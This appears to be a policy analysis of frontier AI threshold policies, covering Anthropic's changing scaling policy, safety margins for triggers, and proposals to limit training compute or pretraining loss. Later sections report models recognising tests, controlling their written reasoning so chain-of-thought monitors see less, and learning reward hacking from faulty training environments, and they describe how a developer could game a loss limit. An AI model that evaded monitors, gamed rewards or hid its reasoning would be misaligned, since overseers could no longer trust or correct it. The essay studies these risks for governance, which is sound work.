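Under a threshold policy, a developer decides in advance which safeguards must be in place before anyone uses a model with a particular ability. The developer can do this without putting a number on the risk. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer would need filters that block requests for such help and strong protection against theft of the model's weights.

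A capability threshold applies to whichever model gets the dangerous ability first. The developer does the same thing whether that is the next model or the tenth, so nobody has to name the model or guess the date. But someone still has to know which ability is dangerous, have a test that detects it, and run the test in time. The safeguard also has to exist, or the developer has to be willing to wait until it does.

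Other dangerous industries use similar rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules using paired indicators. A risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, measures the danger, and a control indicator, such as the share of attacks a filter stops, measures the protection. When the risk indicator reaches its limit, the control indicator must reach a matching level. If it can't, the developer should pause development or release until it can.

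### What the companies' thresholds say

Anthropic published the first version of its threshold policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds.

| Ability | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
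| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the likeliest routes | The same, for well-funded groups |
| Sabotage by AI that people rely on heavily and that has wide access | Publish what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them | AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
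| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Research stronger security, log and monitor all critical development work, and get outside review | The model is safe even from powerful states and malicious insiders |

The ASL-3 protections include automatic filters, controls on which customers can bypass them, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Anthropic plans to carry out the measures in the middle column whatever its competitors do, but it doesn't promise to meet the standards in the right-hand column on its own.

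None of the four thresholds covers hacking. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic's earlier policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible threshold but left the details undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, although no threshold required it to. This is one of the clearest cases of a company holding back a dangerous model.

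OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two capability levels for hacking. A model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at both levels, and also during development at the Critical level.

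Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has a single level. A model reaches it by helping with major cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind therefore defines its level by the resulting damage, whereas OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do. A model could reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's level if, for instance, defenders could repair most of the flaws it found.

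Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Because the 30 days start at that determination, under this rule alone staff could be using the model before any warning comes. A METR comparison of twelve companies' policies, cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that nine set requirements for how often to test.

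### A threshold that a company met before any of its models did

Anthropic considers its research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. Anthropic counts the acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

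Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally gains a factor of 3 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better methods in a year, or a factor of 9 in total. At double the rate, it would gain a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a year.

The definition of this threshold has changed repeatedly. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers could take this to mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified overall progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define in practice.

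On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Nobody can say which model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic didn't identify the future models it had in mind.

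It makes sense to let expectations count, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognize an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Cotra concluded from METR's November assessment that Anthropic had now crossed it.

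Anthropic relied on a forecast to meet this threshold, although threshold policies are meant to make forecasts unnecessary. Outsiders can't properly check the forecast because Anthropic redacted predictions about future models from METR's assessment.

Some of the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. But in the November filing, the company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Ideally, a company would work that out before meeting the threshold.

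### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards, it would have to stop. In February 2026, it replaced this unconditional commitment with one that depends on its competitors.

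Its main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its tests had given ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It added that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

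One company might also have been unable to build the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

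Whether a lone pause would increase the total risk depends on how competitors respond. In the earlier example of four companies with a 1% risk each, the total was 3.9% a year. If one stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 3.0%. The pause increases the total only if it raises each remaining company's risk by more than a third, to above 1.33%. If the company that stops is a careful one with a 0.5% risk, a rise of about a sixth in the others' risks would cancel the benefit. Anthropic's argument could therefore be right, but it needs evidence that Anthropic's absence would make other companies noticeably more dangerous, and the company's published reasons don't include an estimate of this effect.

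Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that meet its research threshold. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will stop waiting if it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless competitors, the situation that originally worried Anthropic.

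Two months before the change, Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measured their risk relative to one another. Each company can cite the others as its reason to continue. The timing is also suspicious if Peter Barnett was right that the original commitments would have required a halt over Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic released that model in the same month it gave up the promise.

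Under the new policy, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must now both approve the risk report if competitors' behaviour plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected its decision. Anthropic had reason to revise a promise it couldn't keep, but it could have done so without leaving out the hardest case.

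Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it has since done so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This shows that it is willing to give up some business for safety, but competitors and governments can't plan around a voluntary pause as they could around a binding rule.

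### How to derive a threshold from expected harm

Companies have mostly chosen their thresholds by judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes to derive common minimum thresholds instead, so that outsiders can compare companies and audit them. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it starts from the expected harm of each route an attacker might take:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total harm across all routes with AI, minus the total without it.

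Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $240 million, of which AI accounts for $140 million. If the developer limits access by checking customers, and this cuts exposure to a tenth of what it would be with open public access, the harm due to AI falls to $14 million. Publishing the weights could increase exposure, since users could then remove the safeguards.

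Most attacks have several steps, and P is the product of the chances of completing each step. Modest help at every step therefore makes the whole attack much more likely to succeed, as in the earlier ten-step example.

For real cyberattacks, the paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It estimates that to keep the additional harm from a model like Mythos below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This implies that public access would cause about $67 billion of additional harm a year. The paper treats these figures as illustrations because they rest on guesses about how AI affects each route and how well access controls work. The $1 billion limit comes from California and New York law, where it applies to a single incident, not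 a year's total.

The paper's proposed threshold doesn't depend on these dollar estimates. It would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step simulated attack that the AI Security Institute used to test Mythos. Every model before 2026 failed. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos, which had succeeded three times in an earlier evaluation, succeeded in 6 of 10. The threshold is easy to understand and hard to dispute, but the paper proposed it after two models had already crossed it. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets.

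To prevent a lucky result from triggering the safeguards, the paper would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval it specifies, known as Clopper–Pearson, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Triggering the safeguards after one success may be a sensible precaution, but that success could still be luck.

The opposite mistake, missing a capability the model has, is probably worse. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all of 10 attempts 35% of the time, and 30 attempts would reduce this to 4%. Testers can also miss a capability by giving the model too little computing power. Models kept improving as testers let them produce up to 100 million tokens of text per attempt, with no sign of levelling off. The paper fixes the limit at 100 million tokens so that companies can't pass by testing with less,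 though a determined attacker could still use more.

The same formula gives no usable threshold for biological weapons, so the danger with perhaps the largest potential death toll has no common threshold. Estimates of how much AI helps at each stage are missing, there have been few attacks from which to estimate N or P, and h could be enormous. The paper uses the formula to identify which evidence researchers should collect, and doesn't suggest a number.

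AI research needs a different method because it could speed up every other route to harm, rather than leading to one particular harm. The paper proposes measuring AI progress, establishing a baseline trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. This would cover the wording of all three companies' AI research thresholds. But a break in the trend becomes visible only after the faster research has happened, a weakness that Anthropic described to investors. Choosing a baseline is also difficult, as the disagreements over the jump to Mythos showed.

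### How far below the danger level must the trigger be?

Even with a perfect definition of danger, a developer needs a safety margin. A model may score just below the trigger, and the developer may not run its next full test for months. Building the safeguards then takes more time, and the test itself may have understated the model's ability. For a steady pace of progress, the trigger should be no higher than

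danger level − g × (T + L) − e

where g is the growth in ability per year, T is the time between tests in years, L is the time needed to put safeguards in place, and e is the possible error in the score.

Suppose the danger level is 200 on the ECI and a developer tests every six months, needs three months to put safeguards in place, and allows for an error of 3.5 points. If ability grows by 14 points a year, it could rise by 7 points before the next test and another 3.5 while the developer prepares. Adding the error gives a margin of 14 points, so the trigger is 186. If the developer stops improving and using its models as soon as one passes the trigger, the preparation time, L, drops out of the formula and the trigger can be 189.5.

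The table shows what happens if progress is faster than the old trend. The factors of 1.3, 2 and 3 are the low, central and high values METR considered plausible for Anthropic's recent acceleration.

| Pace of progress | Points per year | Trigger if development continues | Trigger if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 14 | 186.0 | 189.5 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 18.2 | 182.9 | 187.4 |
| Twice as fast | 28 | 175.5 | 182.5 |
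| 3 times as fast | 42 | 165.0 | 175.5 |

A developer whose models keep improving at three times the old pace would need a trigger of 165. If its best model already scored 170, as in the earlier example, it would be too late to set that trigger. So the developer still needs to forecast how fast ability will grow over the next nine months. That is far easier than predicting years ahead which model will be dangerous, but METR's range shows that even the current pace at one company is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

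The table also shows that, at twice the old pace, a commitment to stop allows the trigger to be 7 points higher, so the developer can keep improving its models for another three months before it has to act. The benefit is greater if the safeguards take longer to build. If preparation took a year and the developer did not pause, the trigger would have to be 175.5 even at the old pace.

Testing every three months would reduce the margin by 3.5 points at the old pace. But Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 because it had found that the shorter interval left too little time for thorough work. Rushed tests are more likely to miss what a model can do, which increases e and may cancel the reduction.

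None of these figures allows for a sudden jump. Mythos scored about 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the index, and allowing for one jump of that size would lower the trigger from 186 to about 180. Uncertainty about the danger level has a larger effect. With the 15-point error from the earlier example, a developer that wants to be 95% sure of acting in time must lower the trigger by 25 points, from 186 to about 161, which is well below a current best score of 170.

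Under its early policy, Anthropic aimed to keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous one, and to test again after at most a fourfold increase. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently a developer uses it. If it grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about 10 months. If it grows ninefold every six months, the buffer lasts about five months.

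In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It replaced the fixed number with informal estimates of how much further development would improve a model. It judged the danger to be minimal while abilities grew smoothly, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later. They are probably necessary now, because progress may be twice as fast.

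A wide margin means applying safeguards to models that turn out to be harmless. This is acceptable when the safeguard is a filter, and Anthropic found the burden of its ASL-3 protections reasonable. It would be much harder to justify halting development a year or two early because a threshold might be lower than expected. Developers can therefore be cautious with safeguards that cause little disruption even if their forecasts are poor, but they need better evidence for more disruptive ones.

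### How specific are the companies' commitments?

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, quoting the relevant passage and explaining their reasoning.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

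| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The top score was lower for setting limits and measuring risk than for any other area, though a threshold policy depends most on this one. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero for looking for dangers they hadn't already listed, so a new kind of dangerous ability might not trigger any safeguards. For loss of control, companies generally described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

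Companies could improve most in governance by copying what others already do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, for example. Companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing, and didn't make clear who could insist on a pause.

The grades measure what companies have promised in writing, not how safely they behave, which could be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They also took their standard from a framework that SaferAI had helped to develop. Inexperience alone doesn't explain the low grades, because adopting the best existing practices would triple the median score, though a company might reasonably object that nuclear engineers had decades to work out their practices. Anthropic's 34% was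 for the policy it had before it dropped the commitment to pause.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from 1 January 2027. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria.

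California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's still unclear what counts as a violation. Because the law doesn't set a common threshold, a company that commits to pausing at a measured limit takes on more legal risk than one that says it may consider pausing. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so departing from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* wouldn't necessarily break the law.

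A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that raises tens of billions of dollars by selling shares. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, outsiders could already check part of a common threshold for hacking by running the simulated attack themselves. To verify a company's claims about access, they would also need to know how often its customer checks fail and how well it protects its weights. No regulator can yet both demand that information from every developer and penalize those that fall short of a common threshold.

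## Can training compute or pretraining loss set the limit?

A developer can apply a capability threshold only once there is a model to test. By then, someone can steal the weights, and staff may already be using the model. Regulators would therefore like a number that developers know before training starts, or can at least measure during training.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer has to plan it months ahead to reserve enough chips. A developer can measure pretraining loss during pretraining and estimate it beforehand from smaller models. Neither number measures danger, so how useful they are for setting a limit depends on how closely they track the model's abilities.

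### How regulators count operations

An operation is one addition or one multiplication. For each token in the training data, each weight in the network takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out how to correct the weights. The total for pretraining is therefore about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. An auditor can check the figure against the hardware. If 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach 10^25 operations in about six days and 10^26 in about 58.

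The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold. It must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The developer can argue to the Commission that a particular model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

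California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must publish information about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework. These thresholds determine which developers must do the safety work, and a developer that does it can train a model of any size.

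### The case for compute as a first filter

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written jointly with Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, is mostly critical of these policies but describes their advantages fairly. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and an operation is the same at every company. When the EU drafted its Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of all training compute, and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a more capable model. The developers that spend the most on compute will probably keep being the first to reach the strongest abilities.

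A filter also doesn't have to be precise, because it only picks out models for evaluators to test properly. If it flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and changes in how developers train models are making such misses more likely.

### What the count leaves out

Training after pretraining can add a lot of ability with very little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

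In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Most rules count the student's training compute but not the teacher's, although the student's ability comes largely from the teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Rules also differ on text that models generate for training other models. The EU counts the operations used to produce it, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, that text accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining compute. No rule counts the separate models that developers build to score answers during reinforcement learning. A count of training operations also can't include the tools that people give a model after training.

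A regulator could close some of these gaps by counting more kinds of compute. But an operation in reasoning training adds more ability than one in pretraining, and nobody knows the ratio well enough to write it into a law.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that lawmakers were relying on pretraining just as its progress might be stalling. OpenAI's loss figures fit this view for 2025 but not for 2026, when loss began to fall much faster. The faster fall doesn't make compute thresholds reliable, though. If better methods and data produced much of it, a developer could have made a model that predicts text far better without using much more compute.

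Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed compute limit quickly goes out of date. If methods improve threefold each year, which is Anthropic's example of normal progress, a model that took 10^26 operations in one year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 the next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after.

### Most Claude models fell below the American line

In December 2026, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosure, adds that many of the models were far below that threshold and that outsiders had usually overestimated their compute. Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limit on the speed of its research could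 stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

"Most" means some models may be above the line, so the disclosure doesn't mean that Anthropic as a company falls outside the state laws. But duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover a model below the line, even if it were the most capable in the world. Anthropic could publish the same information voluntarily, but a competitor in the same position would not have to.

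Anthropic has argued since June that lawmakers should lower the training compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. With methods improving threefold a year, it would take about two years before developers could train an equally capable model with less compute than the new threshold, or about one year if the pace of improvement has doubled. The revenue test would still exempt most small companies. But lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and they would need to learn how fast methods were improving from someone else, because outsiders can't easily see this.

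Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating data. Although the number of operations in one training run has become a poor guide to what that model can do, a company's total supply of computing power is still a useful guide to how fast it can progress.

### Pachocki's common limits

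Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when methods improve as well as when spending rises. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers use loss to pace themselves. They would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become less reliable as models improve, and expects models to get better at recognizing tests.

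*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. If it kept falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half. The new rate is based on few models, but a limit in this range would have to be set soon.

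Pretraining loss is attractive as a limit because one number covers a wide range of abilities and, unlike a benchmark, doesn't run out of hard questions. Developers could also use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. They can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so the limit would apply before a model learns to act on its own.

Pachocki named four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list and answer:

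1. **Companies' figures aren't comparable.** They measure loss on different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "chocolate" a probability of one in eight. If the first treats it as one token, its loss is 2.08. If the second splits it into three tokens with a probability of one half each, its average loss is only 0.69, although it predicted the word no better.
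2. **Loss doesn't tell anyone what to do.** A regulator who learns that a model has reached 0.70 doesn't know whether to strengthen its biology filters or watch it for sabotage.
3. **Loss doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining.** It stays the same however much a developer improves the model afterwards.
4. **Nobody knows how low loss can go.** If the floor on OpenAI's test were 0.6, a fall from 0.73 to 0.70 would remove almost a quarter of the remaining error. If the floor were 0.3, it would remove 7%.

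Differences in how companies split text into tokens are the easiest of these problems to fix. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they were. Several OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was simple. The adjustment is indeed simple, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models in the example the same figure, 0.23. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also build a single test set for all companies fairly easily. It would have to stay secret, or its text would end up in the training data.

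Larsen and colleagues think AI progress should slow down now, so they are less worried about the second and fourth difficulties, which mainly affect when to impose a limit. That reasoning will satisfy people who already want a slowdown. But a government that had to defend a limit of 0.70 rather than 0.65 in court would need evidence of what happens between the two, and so far there is none.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

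Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. The first expands on Pachocki's concession that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports these figures from Kaplan's post. The ability score is Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
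| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Only comparisons between models from the same company are meaningful here. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A safety limit needs an upper bound on ability, but according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

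A limit on pretraining loss could fail to catch more capable models for years. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, it would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and hardly anything else that OpenAI released before 2026. It would have allowed reasoning models and the capabilities that came with them.

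### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the limit. Companies usually want high scores, and evaluators know how to look for inflated ones. Under a loss limit, a company would want its model to look like a poor predictor, and it would lose almost nothing by this because customers don't choose models by their loss. It could change how it finishes pretraining, add a second training goal, or let its training data drift away from the format of the test. After reinforcement learning, the model might be as capable as it would have been otherwise. Lowering a general ability score is harder, since the company has to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

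Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give some real words a probability of zero. A developer could get around a limit with a subtler version. If it suppressed a few unimportant tokens that make up one in every thousand in the test, so that the model gave each a probability of one in a billion, the loss on each would be about 20.7 and the average loss would rise by about 0.02. That would raise a model's loss from 0.68 to 0.70, the whole width of Pachocki's window.

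Auditors could catch this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst cases. They are less sure about changes with an honest purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also raise the measured loss. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could do it easily if it tried. A loss limit would therefore require inspectors inside the companies, which makes it somewhat less appealing as a simple measure.

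Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models. By August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, which it released later. The company has not released the internal model, so a limit that outsiders checked only at release would not have applied to it.

### Would a loss limit push developers towards riskier training?

Kaplan's third objection is the most important, because it implies that a loss limit could make AI more dangerous. A company that couldn't improve its pretraining would put its effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps doing far more of it on a smaller base model. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks that reward a model for success. If even one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach the model to chase scores instead of doing what people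 want. Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, at 2.67. Kaplan thinks stronger base models draw broader lessons from training in good behaviour.

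Four models are a small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognizing tests, which may explain part of its good score. And the audit compared bigger and smaller base models in the same release, whereas a test of Kaplan's claim would compare two equally capable models, one with better pretraining and one with heavier reinforcement learning.

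However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that monitoring models will improve too, which may be true, but better monitors still can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

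Both kinds of training seem to carry risks, and nobody has measured which is riskier for the same gain in ability. The objection is strongest against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed using loss "and other measurements". Kaplan's proposal is closer to Pachocki's than the headlines suggested. It would keep loss as an early warning and add an ability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures.

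However, Kaplan's version uses an ability score taken after all training, when it is too late to stop the training. The reason for wanting a number like loss was to be able to stop it.

### What builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies stop training models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They worry mainly that research would continue, and that companies would store the better methods they discovered until the limit rose. This unused progress, called an overhang, could leak or be stolen, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

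If methods would have lowered OpenAI's loss by 0.156 a year, a six-month limit would hold back a fall of about 0.078. Once the limit ended, a single model could lower the loss by that full amount, which is more than half of the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. A jump this large would be a severe case of Gan's step hazard, the danger of moving to an unfamiliar, stronger model.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the limit. An overhang makes things worse only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the delay, and people can use the delay to improve monitoring and security. Developers could also raise the limit gradually, or keep it. Almost every way of slowing AI creates a similar overhang. For example, a company that moves chips from research to safety work can later move them back.

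They respond to the gap in reinforcement learning by arguing that an incomplete limit can still be useful. They concede that the gap may be wide. Today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, and that AI could build smarter AI despite the limit. The limit would then do little about the danger that worries them most. Their argument for the limit depends on developers treating it as a first agreement to build on. It could fail if signing the agreement made governments think the problem was solved, though they consider that less likely. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, so that fewer improvements would build up.

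### How each measure would have sorted actual models

Suppose regulators had set three limits before 2025: 10^26 operations of training compute, a pretraining loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale, and an ability score of 140. OpenAI doesn't publish its compute, but GPT-4.5 was its largest model at release, and the reasoning training that produced o3 probably took much less compute than GPT-4.5's extra pretraining.

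| Model | Compute line | Loss line | Ability line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Probably under | Not crossed | Under |
| GPT-4.5 | Probably over | Crossed | Under |
| o3 | Probably under | Not crossed | Over |

A limit on either training compute or pretraining loss would have flagged GPT-4.5 but missed o3, even though o3 matched the best team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Only a limit on ability would have caught o3, and only after OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI didn't treat either model as having reached its High threshold, so in practice flagging the wrong one would have done little harm.

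A loss limit would have worked better than a compute limit for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's loss was 0.250 on Anthropic's scale, compared with 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. A limit of 0.26 would have stopped Mythos Preview before reinforcement learning began, when nobody could yet have tested the hacking ability that later led Anthropic to restrict it. The compute limit might well have missed it, since Anthropic's disclosure covers models that advanced the frontier. But the same loss limit would also have stopped Claude Fable 5, which had the same loss and which Anthropic opened to the public in June with safeguards and without a catastrophe.

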